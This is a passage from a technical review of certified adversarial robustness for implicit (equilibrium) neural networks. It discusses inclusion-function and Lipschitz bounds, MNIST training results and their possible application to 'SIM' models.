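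The second bound, an inclusion function, gives a lower and an upper value for every state. It solves a state equation of twice the size, in which positive weights connect lower values to lower values and upper values to upper values, and negative weights swap the two, except on the diagonal. For example, with a = −0.5, b = 1 and an input between 0.9 and 1.1, the two equations are x = −0.5x + 0.9 and x = −0.5x + 1.1. Their solutions, 0.6 and 0.733, are the exact limits of the state. Plain interval arithmetic would swap the values on the diagonal too, giving a range of 0.467 to 0.867, which is three times as wide. The condition on μ(A) also guarantees that the doubled equation has exactly one solution. For a layered network, the method is the same as IBP.

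Jafarpour and colleagues trained models with 100 hidden units on MNIST. In the first experiment, they added the Lipschitz bound to the loss as a penalty and varied its coefficient from 0 to 0.1. A larger coefficient raised certified accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. They plot and describe the drop in clean accuracy but don't give a number for it. Certified accuracy stayed far below accuracy under FGSM and PGD, so this bound was very loose.

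The second experiment used the inclusion function. After ten epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, the budget rose gradually to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, and the worst-case loss grew to 75% of the total. The table gives the results at a budget of 0.1.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.04% |
| With the inclusion function | 83.13% | 85.84% |

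Certified accuracy is only 2.7 points below accuracy under attack, so the bound was nearly tight on the network trained with it. But for layered networks at the same budget, Mao and colleagues report 98.3% certified and 98.9% clean accuracy with IBP, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for ordinary training. They used a convolutional network and tuned it much more thoroughly, so the 15-point difference does not show that implicit models are harder to certify.

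Both bounds apply to the SIM models without modification. A row sum of at most 0.99 implies that μ(A) is at most 0.99, and the direct path D only adds one more interval to each score. The inclusion function would be better, because its intervals are never wider than those from the sensitivity matrix (this follows from the two equations but is not in the paper). Jafarpour and colleagues needed about 11 seconds to check 10,000 images on a model with 100 states. SIM's models have 112 states and may need more iterations, but the check would still be fast.

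The result of this check is hard to predict. The ordinarily trained implicit model had zero certified accuracy at 0.1, and SIM's training does not include a bound either, but 0.1 is almost 13 times SIM's larger budget. If the l1 penalty works as Tsai and colleagues claim, the l1 models should have higher certified accuracy than the perspective models at one and two grey levels. This comparison would not depend on the choice of attack.

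SIM could also adopt the weaker condition during training. Like the row-sum limit, a limit on μ(A) is convex and applies to each row separately, so the problem would remain convex and still split by row. Setting the limit at zero would stop loops from enlarging the Lipschitz bound. But the rescaled baseline would violate that limit because its A has zeros on the diagonal and positive row sums, so the new model could probably match the baseline only approximately. Neither group tested this combination.
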